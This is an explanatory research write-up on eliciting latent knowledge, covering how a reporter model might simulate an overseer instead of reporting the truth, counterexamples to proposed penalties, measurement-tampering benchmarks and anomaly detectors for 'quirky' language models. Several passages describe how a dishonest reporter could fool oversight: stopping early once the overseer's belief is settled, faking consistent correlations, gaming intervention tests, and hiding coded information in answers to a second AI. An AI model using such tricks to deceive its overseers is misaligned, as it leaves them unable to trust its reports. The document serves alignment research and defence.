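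### When belief settles before the fact

If the penalty for reading each further variable is very large, a reporter does best to follow the predictor's computation from the beginning and answer as soon as the penalty for reading more would outweigh the improvement in its answer. It can also look for an argument that settles the question early, perhaps by running a faster and less accurate simulation. A long search can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of letting the reporter skip the rest of the predictor's computation.

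An honest reporter, such as the translator, would stop only when it had established whether the diamond is there. In training, the overseer's belief is always correct, so a reporter can answer just as well by establishing what the overseer will believe. A reporter that stops once it has established either one will sometimes finish sooner than the translator. The table lists invented cases and how many seconds into the video each reporter can answer.

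| Case | Translator | Human simulator | Reporter that stops early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the camera sticks on a picture of the diamond at second 10, and nobody enters the room | "Yes" at 100 | "Yes" at 100 | "Yes" at 10 |
| Training: a thief takes the diamond at second 20, and the screen rips at second 90 | "No" at 20 | "No" at 100 | "No" at 20 |
| After training: a thief disables the camera at second 10 and takes the diamond at second 60 | "No" at 60 | "Yes" at 100 | "Yes" at 10 |

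On the two training cases, the translator waits for an average of 60 seconds of simulated events, the simulator for 100, and the reporter that stops early for 15. All three give correct answers, so the penalty selects the one that stops early.

That reporter then fails on the case in the bottom row, which follows a counterexample by Christiano and colleagues. A very competent thief first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond. The thief leaves no clues and will carry out the theft only if nobody can detect it. When the thief alters the camera, it is unclear whether the diamond will be taken, but it is clear that the overseer won't believe it is gone, so the reporter immediately answers "Yes".

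The same failure can occur without a thief. The AI that operates the vault searches for actions that lead to good reports, and disabling the camera early gets a "Yes" from this reporter. If developers train the reporter only on questions that the overseer can answer confidently, it can stop even sooner, saying "Yes" as soon as the overseer seems very unlikely to become confident that the diamond is gone.

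The penalty favours learning the shortcut only if the shortcut saves time on some training questions. If the stuck camera case were removed from the table, the translator and the reporter that stops early would receive the same penalty. But developers would have to remove every case in which the overseer's belief is settled before the fact is, without knowing which arguments a reporter might find.

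### Reading fewer variables

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ways to elicit latent knowledge. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mainly to proposals that overcame every counterexample it had already listed. Several entrants tried to use the difference in which internal variables the reporters read, without relying on the order of computation.

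Some proposals would penalise the reporter for the number of variables it reads. Others would train a *reconstructor*, a model that sees the same variables as the reporter and tries to predict the video from them. They would penalise the reporter if the reconstructor succeeds, since a reporter that doesn't need the video doesn't need to read variables that reveal it.

These proposals also fail in the case of the competent thief if the reporter can choose different variables for each input. One variable that records the state of the camera may be enough to determine what the overseer will believe, while what happens to the diamond depends on many variables that describe the thief. On such inputs, the reporter will be dishonest because it reads fewer variables if it answers from the overseer's belief. The camera variable might also reveal less of the video than the variables needed to establish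 the truth, so the reconstructor doesn't solve the problem.

Developers could instead limit the reporter to a small, fixed set of variables for each question. This could work in the Game of Life, where a question about one place and time concerns a particular patch of the grid. But a predictor might store information as a list of sentences in some internal language. The position of the sentence about the diamond could then depend on what else the predictor had recorded, and in what order. No fixed set of positions would reliably contain that sentence, so an honest reporter would be unable to answer. The reporter therefore has to be able to choose which variables it reads, which makes the competent thief a problem again.

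Another option is to give many reporters different random sets of variables, in the hope that some sets allow translation but not simulation. This works if each method needs a few particular variables. Suppose translation needs two, simulation needs ten others, and each variable has a 50% chance of being included. A quarter of the sets then allow translation, and only one in 1,024 of those also allows simulation. But information about the video may be spread across many variables. If any 500 of 1,000 variables are enough to translate and any 50 are enough to simulate, every set that allows translation also allows simulation. The Alignment Research Center says that cleverer ways of choosing the variables might improve the odds but would face the same counterexample.

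### Compressing the predictor's state

Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer were among the prize winners who proposed compressing the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. A separate model would turn the state into a shorter summary that is enough to answer a large set of questions. Developers could make the summary as short as possible, or penalize it if another model can reconstruct the video from it. This is meant to discard the details a reporter would need to predict the overseer's beliefs, while keeping what it needs to answer honestly.

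The compressor can defeat this by simulating the overseer. It computes the probability the overseer would assign to each combination of answers to the questions in S, then uses those probabilities to encode the answers as efficiently as possible. The result is very short, reveals nothing about the video beyond what the answers imply, and contains all of the overseer's mistakes.

This counterexample requires a lot of computation. In its simplest form, the compressor has to go through every possible world. Even if it goes through only combinations of answers, there are about 10^30 of these for 100 yes-or-no questions. Some settings allow approximations that need less computation, but the Alignment Research Center treats their availability as an additional pessimistic assumption. It expects the best practical compressor to translate in some places and imitate people in others. Even so, compression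 seems to make a bad reporter's task harder.

### Requiring small changes to have small effects

Another prize winner, Sam Marks, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. A thief might make a series of attempts, each time raising a screen that shows a film of the undisturbed room. The screen takes one second to go up in the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt after that. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up entirely between two frames of the video.

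The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happens in both. The simulator reports the theft in the first nine attempts but says the diamond is safe in the tenth. Its answer can change suddenly because the overseer infers what happened from the picture, and a small change in the world can remove the only visible clue. A penalty could therefore apply when the predictor's internal states are close in two cases but the reporter's answers are far apart. It could use questions whose answers people expect to change gradually, such as the position of an object.

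The difficulty is measuring how far apart two cases are. If a predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to its state but can change the description from a safe diamond to a stolen one. The translator then has to change its answer abruptly, and the simulator may be the more continuous of the two. Developers might train the predictor to use a smoother representation, but it isn't clear that one always exists. The world itself can also change abruptly, as when a slightly harder push sends a ball over a ledge. The Alignment Research Center looked for a definition of continuity that avoids these problems but did not find one.

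### Changing an answer and recomputing the rest

Demski's prize-winning entry intervenes on the predictor's state to test whether the reporter reads causes. A person asks the reporter questions about a case, then proposes a change, such as "What if the alarm had gone off?" An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter say the alarm went off, then recomputes everything in the predictor that depends on the changed variables. The person judges whether the reporter's new answers to other questions are plausible.

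This might favor translation. For example, if the reporter reads the alarm's variable, changing that variable affects the noise and the guard's response but doesn't put a thief in the building. A simulator reads only the video, so the algorithm has to change the video to show an alarm. Nothing else in the predictor depends on the video, but the simulator infers causes from it and may then report a thief. The person can tell that this is wrong, because setting off an alarm shouldn't create a thief.

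The test is easiest to define when each answer depends on a fixed group of variables. A predictor that stores sentences in unpredictable places has no such groups. If the reporter can look anywhere, it can also fake its response to an intervention. It chooses one part of the predictor's computation as a signal and simulates the overseer while that signal looks normal. If the signal has been altered, the reporter decodes the alteration as a description of the proposed change and says what a person would expect to follow from it.

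Writing "the alarm went off" into the signal might change 20 variables, whereas a realistic intervention might change 1,000. The algorithm looks for the smallest change, so it selects the message. The reporter's answers then pass every plausibility test, although they are unrelated to what the predictor's alarm would have caused.

### Sending predictions through a model of a person

Another group of proposals limits the reporter to reading a model of human thought. In *ELK Proposal*, the predictor has to do part of its computation in a frozen copy of the overseer's world model. An encoder writes the predictor's current state into this copy, the copy runs for a while, and a decoder passes the result back to the predictor. At the end, the encoder writes the predictor's conclusions into the copy, and the reporter reads the answer from there.

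Honest translation lets the copy do useful work, but if the encoder only imitated the overseer's beliefs, the predictor would waste its time in the copy and make worse predictions. Developers would choose at random when to transfer, so the encoder couldn't tell whether the predictor was about to think further or answer a question.

Hubinger found a counterexample in which the encoder computes what additional cameras in the room would show and truthfully passes these imaginary pictures to the human model instead of a translation. In training, the pictures give the human model an accurate view, so its reasoning is about as useful as it would be with an honest translation. Outside training, something may happen that would fool the imaginary cameras too. The pictures then don't reveal that the diamond is gone, even though the predictor has that information.

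The Alignment Research Center describes an even less honest way to use the human model. When the predictor needs the result of a calculation, it describes an invented world where a computer is running that calculation and the output affects what happens next. The human model then works out the answer. This helps the predictor a great deal, but the human model's beliefs have almost no connection with the real room. *ELK Proposal* estimates a 90% chance that every simple design has at least one counterexample.

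### Predicting measurements in language models

One way to approximate heads that branch off early is to train probes at successive layers of a language model. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) also built four datasets in which a model predicts several measurements and has to report the fact behind them. The measurements correspond to the camera's picture, and a model that predicts them very well may have learned when they are misleading.

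In the simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a diamond, then runs code for a protector and a robber. The three measurements are the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness, and whether its printed contents include a diamond. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with a rock of the same hardness, and the protector's code rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements indicate a diamond even though it is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a *fake positive*, and a case where the diamond is still there a *real positive*.

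The training data contain 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements are always correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives. Nobody tells the model which ones are fake. Roger and colleagues score a method by the probability that it rates a random real positive higher than a random fake one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Their baseline trains a model on the trusted examples and relies on it to generalize. They expect this to work if the untrusted cases aren't too different and if the fact is easier to compute than the combined measurements. The second condition also applies to the reporters. On a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, some methods that relied on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they tended to rate tampered cases higher than genuine ones.

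Roger and colleagues took the model's activations from the position where it predicts the combined measurement, because they thought information about the fact was most likely to be there. They did not penalise their probes for reading late variables. One of their methods, *probing after concept erasure*, is closer to the compression proposals. It removes the direction in the activations that best separates cases where all measurements are positive from the rest, then trains a probe on trusted examples using what remains. If the model represents the fact and the measurements in different directions, the probe should find the fact.

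This method was one of four that beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. According to the paper's text, the four remained far from the performance of a probe trained on the true answers, but according to its summary table they came close. On the stories, probing after concept erasure did better than the baselines but worse than a method that looks for disagreement among the measurements. On a fourth dataset, about whether programs are correct, no method made much progress, and the baselines did better than the more elaborate methods. The models there were poor at predicting the measurements, so they may not have had the knowledge that a probe was supposed to find.

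These results show that removing information about the measurements can sometimes help a probe find the truth. They come from models of at most 7 billion parameters and from tampering that the researchers wrote into the data. The experiments also don't test the competent thief, because nothing in them favoured a reporter that stopped early.

### Asking whether the reason is normal

In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from November 2022, Christiano describes an approach in which developers would look for an explanation of why the predictor usually predicts that the camera will show a diamond, instead of training a reporter to answer questions. They would then check whether the same explanation applies to a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation, that a stable object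 keeps reflecting light into the camera, no longer applies. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* flags such cases by how the model arrives at its output, even if the input and output look ordinary.

The proposed test doesn't require developers to know which explanations are bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tries to steal it in 90% of cases, a defense stops the thief in 9.95%, and tampering makes it look safe in 0.05%. Developers are confident that bad explanations account for less than 0.1% of cases, so they consider every set of explanations that covers at least 99.9%. One such set leaves out tampering, so the test flags a new case that only tampering explains. Every such set includes the successful defense, so the test accepts a new case explained by that defense.

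A defense that is rare in training causes a false alarm. If it makes up only 0.03% of cases, developers can leave out both the defense and the tampering and still cover 99.92% of cases. The test then flags a clever new way of protecting the diamond just as it flags a theft. Christiano suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defense affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond safe, whereas a thief has to tamper with each sensor. Checking for this common cause might distinguish the two cases, but the Alignment Research Center had mostly postponed the idea until it had a better definition of an explanation.

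It also offered no reliable way to find explanations, and said there was a good chance that this would prove impossible. The method must also be unable to single out individual cases as good or bad, because it could then leave out the explanation of any case.

Christiano recommends experiments on small systems. One uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors, which always fire 200 steps apart in training because a single glider travels from one to the other. The detector has to notice when two separate gliders produce the same timing. He expects an ordinary reporter to do this easily, since there is little reason for a human simulator to be easier to learn than a translator in this setting. We would therefore learn little from a trained reporter's success here about cases where simulation is easier to learn than translation. He considers anomaly detection the better subject for experiments,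 because hard versions of it already arise in existing models.

### Anomaly detectors on "quirky" models

The research group EleutherAI trained language models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested whether a detector that had seen only normal behavior could recognize the unreliable rule (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025). They replaced the two names with 32, because earlier detectors could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. They trained the detectors on easy questions with four of the names that signalled accurate answers, and tested them on hard questions with other names.

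Some detectors measured how far the model's activations were from their usual pattern. Others estimated how much the answer would change if the researchers replaced the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. The second kind resembles the causal-intervention proposal because it examines what the model's answer depends on. A score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

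| Model | Distance from usual activations | Best detector based on effects on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The estimates of cause and effect therefore added little on average. In an earlier account of this work, the *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, EleutherAI likewise reported that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

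The scores varied widely between tasks. Llama's mean score was between 0.89 and 0.97 on every arithmetic task, but only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment. Llama had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on both of those tasks, so the detectors missed a real change in behavior. Mistral's mean score on the population questions was 0.91.

The detectors worked almost as well, and often slightly better, when the unreliable rule happened to give the right answer. We would expect this if they respond to how the model produces an answer instead of to its mistakes. They might also have responded to some remaining similarity among the Bob-like names, since they did best where the activations for the two groups of names were easy to separate.

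Johnston and colleagues think that such detectors may be useful where the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. Their detectors did worse on Llama, the more capable of the two models tested. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend, and earlier work on harmful requests found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models.

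## Do consistency checks across many answers make simulation costlier?

A human simulator works on each case separately, so its answers about one video may not be consistent with its answers about another. The direct translator's answers should be consistent without extra work, because they all come from the predictor's model of how the world behaves. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest running the predictor on many inputs and penalizing a reporter if its answers form an implausible pattern, even when each answer looks plausible by itself.

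Consistency checks might make simulation take more computation. To keep a false story consistent, a reporter would have to work out its answers for other inputs too. If developers choose those inputs at random, the reporter can't identify which ones matter, and the number of possible situations is exponentially large. Answering honestly might then take the least computation.

### Two suspects in separate rooms

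Suppose two suspects falsely claim that they had dinner together. They can agree on the restaurant and the time beforehand, but a detective who questions them separately can ask who paid or what was on the next table. Two people who really had dinner together could answer from memory, but the suspects have to guess any answer they didn't prepare. If they guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions, the chance that all their answers match is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

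A reporter's runs on different inputs are in a similar position. They share one program, which corresponds to the suspects' agreed story, but no run has access to the other inputs.

Complexity theory has a formal version of this idea. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover, which may be lying. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. As Christiano and colleagues explain, it therefore can't convince the verifier of any claim that would take more memory than that to check. Two provers that can't communicate have to find a story that holds up whatever each of them is asked. In general they can't do this even in exponential time, so honesty is the best policy on a much broader class of problems.

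The analogy is a reason to hope that consistency checks favor translation, but it doesn't prove that they do. The verifier in these proofs follows a procedure that catches false claims with high probability, whereas an overseer has only beliefs about how the world usually behaves, and some of them are wrong.

### A suspicious correlation

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a pattern that people could look for. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Some of the vault's action sequences have a property X, such as repeatedly reading one location in memory, which looks innocuous but can corrupt nearby memory and help to take over the camera. When X is present, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering. The overseer can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but doesn't see its significance and assigns tampering a 1% probability. Both assign a 1%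 probability to a successful defense and, in this example, treat it as independent of tampering.

The diamond looks safe if either event happens. The predictor gives this a probability of 1 − 0.51 × 0.99, or 49.5%, and the overseer gives it 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%.

In cases with X, the translator reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defense 1% of the time. Because these answers are independent, it reports both about 0.5% of the time (0.49 × 0.01).

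The simulator gets its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe in 49.5% of them. It then uses the overseer's model to explain each one. Given that the diamond looks safe, the overseer's probability of tampering is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50%. The probability of a defense is the same, and the probability of both is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.5%. Across all cases with X, the simulator therefore reports tampering in 25%, a defense in 25%, and both in 0.25%. Independent events with those frequencies would happen together in about 6% of cases.

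Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's figure for both events as 0.5%, but this is correct only among cases where the diamond looks safe. Across all cases with X, the figure is half as large, so the correlation is slightly stronger than they suggest.

The size of the effect follows a simple rule. If P_H and P_AI are the overseer's and the predictor's probabilities that the diamond looks safe given X, then in this example

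(simulator's frequency of both events) / (frequency if they were independent) = P_H / P_AI

Here the ratio is 0.0199 / 0.495, or about 0.04. The simulator's answers are negatively correlated when the overseer underestimates how often the diamond will look safe, and positively correlated when the overseer overestimates it. They are uncorrelated when the overseer and the predictor agree about the video, even if they disagree about its causes.

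To apply the penalty, developers would run the reporter on many inputs and record each time whether X is present, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. The counts for the 16 combinations show whether the overseer's estimate is too high or too low, and so which correlation to penalize. Real events would rarely be independent, since the vault might have resources for only one of them. But when the overseer underestimates how often the diamond will look safe, the simulator's answers are still more negatively correlated than the translator's.

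### Faking the right correlations

Christiano and colleagues suspect that a bad reporter can always pass consistency checks somehow. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple explanations to choose among consistent stories.

Their cheating reporter starts with the simulator's probabilities. It looks for sets of three properties, such as X, tampering and a successful defense, where simulation will produce a suspicious correlation. It then shifts its probabilities in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the video, and repeats this for as many sets as it needs.

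The table shows the answers the reporters would output for 10,000 cases with X. The last row shows a hypothetical correction that removes the correlation completely. The figures are rounded.

| Reporter | Tampering only | Defense only | Both | Neither | Diamond reported safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 4,851 | 51 | 49 | 5,049 | 100 |
| Human simulator | 2,463 | 2,463 | 25 | 5,049 | 2,488 |
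| Corrected simulator | 2,057 | 2,057 | 838 | 5,049 | 2,895 |

The corrected simulator's answers are independent and fit the videos as well as the translator's do, but the corrected simulator reports a safe diamond even more often than the ordinary one. This check only tests the relationship between the answers. The overseer can tell that X makes the diamond more likely to look safe, but not whether X helps the defense or the tampering.

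To make the correction, the reporter has to determine whether the overseer's estimate for the video is too high or too low. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs with X, which could take more computation than honest translation.

Christiano and colleagues avoid this extra computation with a model of intermediate size. In their example, the overseer's model has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10^12 N. Suppose that running a model takes one step per node and that translation visits 1% of the predictor's nodes, as in the earlier computation example. Translation then takes 10^10 N steps. Running the predictor ten times takes 10^13 N steps, a thousand times as many. Running the intermediate model a million times takes only 2 × 10^6 N steps, so the simulator could be thousands of times faster than the translator. These figures assume that inference in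 the small models is easy. If it is hard, the simulator may lose its advantage.

### What the intermediate model misses

One reader objected that such a small model would miss most of what the predictor has learned. It might recognize the memory attack, but not a more unusual method that only the predictor can follow. If developers check many inputs that use the unusual method, the cheating reporter won't correct its answers and will fail the checks, while the translator will pass. If the consistency penalty is weighted heavily enough, training should then favor the translator.

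The reply was that the cheating reporter can do slightly worse on consistency if it is much faster and simpler. The most suspicious correlations probably arise where the predictor and the overseer disagree most, and a model slightly better than the overseer's is likely to detect many of those disagreements. Even a rough estimate of the overseer's error removes much of the correlation. The reader still expected a model of size 2N to fix only a small fraction of the discrepancies, and neither side had measurements to settle the question.

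Putting more weight on consistency may also backfire. The overseer is systematically wrong about how some things are related, so the translator's honest answers will sometimes look inconsistent to the overseer. A cheating reporter can add correlations that look better than the truth, and a larger penalty for inconsistency then helps the cheating reporter. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out consistency checks. They describe their argument as far from watertight and think some check might still give translation a large advantage.

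### Rewarding informative answers

Several entrants in the prize competition proposed rewarding answers that carry information about the predictor's internal state. The simulator gives the same answer whenever two cases produce the same video, while the translator can give different answers. Developers could therefore favor reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state or are hard to predict.

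The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Its answers can vary more than honest ones. In the example above, when X is present and the diamond looks safe, the diamond is safe about 2% of the time, so an honest answer carries about 0.14 bits of information on average. A reporter that samples its answers from the overseer's probabilities says "safe" about half the time, so its answers carry almost a full bit.

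Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter only if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. If the second AI has limited computing power, random answers might not help it, whereas honest ones describe the situation in a simple form. However, the two AIs could develop a code, with the reporter hiding information in its choice of words or in its answers to questions the overseer can't check.

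Developers could restrict the reporter to short, fixed answers and require them to be consistent with one another. The reporter then couldn't make up each answer independently, which should make it much harder to compute a code for hiding information in them. But the observations usually leave many details open, especially when tampering is possible, so a reporter might still hide information in its choice of a consistent false story. The Alignment Research Center doesn't know whether this is always feasible. It treats the possibility as an additional pessimistic assumption, and it gave prizes to proposals that only this harder kind of code could defeat.

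Requiring separately trained reporters to agree is less promising. If training tends to produce simulators, they will agree with one another, and an honest reporter will be the outlier. For practical use, Christiano and colleagues instead recommend training many different reporters and treating an action as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm when a person would see nothing wrong is probably not simulating that person. This reasoning fails if developers reward reporters for raising alarms or merely for being different.

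### Consistent answers with the wrong meaning

A reporter can pass every logical check and still connect the overseer's words to the wrong things. Suppose it takes "diamond" to mean the image of a diamond, "thief" to mean the image of a thief, and "room" to mean the picture on the screen. Under those meanings, "The diamond is in the room", "There is no thief in the room" and "If the diamond is in the room, nobody has carried it off" can all be true at once, even if the real diamond has been stolen.

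Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Asking more questions will expose an interpretation that fits by accident, but not one that the reporter constructs to agree with whatever the overseer believes. The theorem doesn't show that such an interpretation is short or quick to compute, so it leaves open whether translation is shorter or quicker.

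Checks on how things change over time, like the one in the Game of Life, can have the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues note that when tampered sensors make one situation look like another, a reporter scores best by describing the situation the overseer appears to see.

Christiano and colleagues therefore hoped to examine *why* a reporter is consistent. The overseer expects that a diamond in the room after ten minutes will still be there after eleven. The translator's answers might fit this pattern because a neuron for "diamond present at ten minutes" has a strong connection to one for "diamond present at eleven", whereas the simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that does. Training could select a reporter together with an explanation of its consistency, and prefer explanations that are simple or that depend on the predictor's structure. In 2021 this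 was probably the approach that excited them most, but they had no good definition of a "reason" for consistency.

### Training language models on consistent answers

Recent experiments train language models to be consistent without any human labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels D that maximizes

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

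P(D) is the sum of the log probabilities that a pretrained model assigns to each label given all the others. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to a math problem as correct, and α sets the balance between the two. The researchers then train the model on the labels they find.

On TruthfulQA, a test that includes common misconceptions, the trained model was 90.9% accurate, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the correct labels. Another task was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. Human annotators were right about 60% of the time and the model 79.7%, so its labels reflected something the annotators missed. But little would have led the model to represent those annotators' guesses, so this test doesn't show what happens when a mistaken belief is easy to predict. TruthfulQA is closer to that case, although Wen and colleagues couldn't check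 whether the model had seen the benchmark during pretraining.

Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to the requirement that the labels predict one another, but the explicit logical checks also helped. Without them, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell moderately, and on a task of choosing the more helpful and harmless response, the search almost always gave every example the same label.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) analyzes such methods theoretically. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, and shows that maximizing coherence is the same as minimizing description length when the pretrained model supplies the probabilities. If the model gives one set of labels a probability of 2^(−20) and another 2^(−35), they take 20 and 35 bits to describe, and the method selects the first. This favors the truth only if the model can predict true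 labels from one another more easily than labels that reflect shared human mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method could not solve. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to choose the better poem. The model did no better than chance, because its pretraining had not led it to associate mentions of the sun with better poems.

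The opposite problem arises when a feature other than truth stands out in the data. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods on datasets built to contain such features, and all of the methods performed worse. Combining several predictors helped with some of the features but did not remove the problem. Earlier results may have been too optimistic because they came from idealized datasets. What an overseer would believe could be another such feature, and in real use there would be no correct labels for checking whether a model had learned it.

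## Can the overseer be made too strong or too obscure to simulate cheaply?

Penalties and consistency checks act on the reporter, but developers can also change the overseer that a dishonest reporter has to imitate. If AI systems help the overseer, the dishonest reporter also has to predict what those systems would find. If the predictor contains little information about people, the dishonest reporter has to learn about them some other way. Either change could make simulating the overseer harder while the difficulty of translating the predictor's knowledge stays roughly the same, as long as the questions still use the same concepts.

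### Better-informed labels

Christiano and colleagues consider a series of better-informed overseers, starting with the human operator who plans the deception. A simulator of this person still misses attacks that rely on physics no human understands. A human operator could carry out such an attack only by accident and would be as surprised by its effects as an observer, so the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Christiano and colleagues admit that an accident is not the most likely explanation for such an effective plan. The best explanation might be that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is choosing the actions, and a simulator that inferred this could give even worse answers.

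AI assistants could teach the operator the missing physics. Developers might train them by methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which break a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these methods work and that the assistants honestly describe what they discover. The operator can then plan attacks that the original human concepts can't express, and a simulator limited to those concepts mislabels the attacks.

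Their counterexample is that gradient descent may acquire knowledge with less computation than science needs, even when AI systems do the science. A network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the predictor. Suppose the predictor takes 10^24 operations to train, developers have another 10^23 available, and assistants that could explain everything the predictor has learned would take 10^26. People then learn only part of what the predictor has learned. A simulator that uses the best understanding they can reach with those 10^23 operations gives answers that look right to everyone in training, but it still misses attacks that rely on what people haven't learned.

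A builder could try to show that people and their assistants can learn anything gradient descent can, with similar resources. Christiano and colleagues say this would undermine the counterexample, but they don't see how to show it.

People might instead adopt whatever model of the world gradient descent finds. Imitative generalization, the method described earlier for learning information that people can use, would search for the change to their world model that most improves their predictions. If it searches as well as ordinary training does, their predictions would be no worse than the predictor's. But the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". It might also keep those labels but change what they refer to, which is worse if nobody notices. People could then predict the video very well but be unable to label anything else.

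Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the source code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. Discovering the rules might have taken civilization tens of thousands of years. With the code and a way to watch it run, people might need only a few years to work out which parts of it correspond to familiar objects. The right match might seem obvious once found, but a training method would need to specify how people recognize it, and they can't yet do that. Without such a rule, a search for a reporter may again find a simulator that makes the best inferences it can, with the available compute, in the best model people can understand.

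Many entrants in the prize competition proposed giving the overseer AI assistants. The Alignment Research Center replied that its human simulator already imitates the limit of a process in which people use each AI to help train the next. The center accepts that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex for training to select, or might answer every question correctly. Showing this would require a new argument for why the process is complex and why that complexity matters for predicting the training labels.

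### One simple labeling process and one assisted by AI

Christiano had sketched an argument of this kind earlier in 2021, as the second step of his two-headed training scheme. In the first step, requiring the heads to agree recovers the bits used on translation, so at best the two ways of answering take the same net number of bits. The second step is meant to give translation an advantage.

In the *simple* labeling process, a person who is part of the scene answers questions about it. In the *complex* process, people collect camera footage, answers from many witnesses and records from computers, and work out the truth with help from AI systems. They can also label imagined scenes that a generative model produces. A small dataset contains cases where the simple process gets the right answer. A large dataset contains those cases plus perhaps a tenth as many where the simple process makes a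 mistake that the complex process catches.

Developers use one head for the final answers, and it has to fit the large dataset. The other head only has to agree with it on the small dataset. Christiano supposes that each head could be a translator (10,000 bits), a simulator of the simple process (1,000 bits) or a simulator of the assisted process (2,000 bits), on top of the N bits for the world model. Two identical heads need only one description, but their agreement saves no further bits.

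| Answering head | Other head | Bits for both heads | Bits saved by agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | Simple simulator | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Translator | Assisted simulator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Translator | Translator | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Assisted simulator | Translator | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Assisted simulator | Assisted simulator | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
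| Assisted simulator | Simple simulator | At least 2,000 | Fewer than 1,000 | More than N + 1,000 |
| Simple simulator | Any | – | – | Does not fit the large dataset |

The pair that fits the data in the fewest bits answers by translating and uses the simple simulator only to get the reduction in bits. It takes 1,000 fewer bits than most of the alternatives, which is the difference between the two simulators. The second-to-last row also assumes that the simple and assisted processes usually agree anyway, so requiring them to agree rules out few world models.

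Christiano calls these assumptions "somewhat-heroic" and says that several could easily fail. The honest pair's lead is small compared with the number of bits that agreement has to save. If agreement saved 8,500 bits instead of 10,000, the honest pair would take N + 2,500 bits, and the assisted simulator would take fewer. In the earlier example, agreement saves only 4,000 bits and the honest pair takes N + 7,000, so it would take fewer bits than the simulator only if the assisted process took more than 7,000 bits to simulate.

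### Simulating an overseer that uses equally large models

The scheme works only if the assisted process takes more bits to simulate than the simple one. Christiano expects this mainly because a network can't easily simulate another network as large as itself. Suppose a network takes 10^12 steps to answer a question, and the overseer consults a hundred assistants of the same size. Reproducing their work would take 10^14 steps, a hundred times what the network can do.

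The instruction "run a hundred copies of this network" is very short, but the simulator doesn't have enough computation to carry it out. It needs a shortcut for predicting the result, and that shortcut takes extra bits to specify. If the assistants debate each other, for instance, the simulator might have to predict how a game between models like itself would end. Christiano doesn't think such a shortcut necessarily takes a huge number of bits. It only has to take more than simulating an unassisted person.

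His biggest concern is that the simple simulator may need similar tricks to run fast enough. If both simulators took 2,000 bits, the honest pair would take N + 2,000 bits, the same as the assisted simulator, and would lose its advantage.

Some prize entrants proposed training the reporter on a series of overseers, H(1) to H(N), each more careful than the last, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objects that the reporter might instead learn to imitate an overseer slightly more careful than H(N), who could still miss some kinds of tampering.

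Developers could attach the number n to each label and require the reporter to reproduce the mistakes of the earlier overseers, which no single H(M) would make. The simplest solution is then probably a model of how the labels were produced, given n. If the project had ten rounds and someone asks for the answer of overseer 1,000, such a model might treat the number as a typing error and predict the result.

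### Keeping the model ignorant of people

The opposite approach is to leave the overseer unchanged and withhold information about people from the model. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues for more safety research on systems that work without human models, while acknowledging that avoiding such models seems difficult. It distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, which are what a human simulator models. One such procedure is approving what looks good to them with limited time and information.

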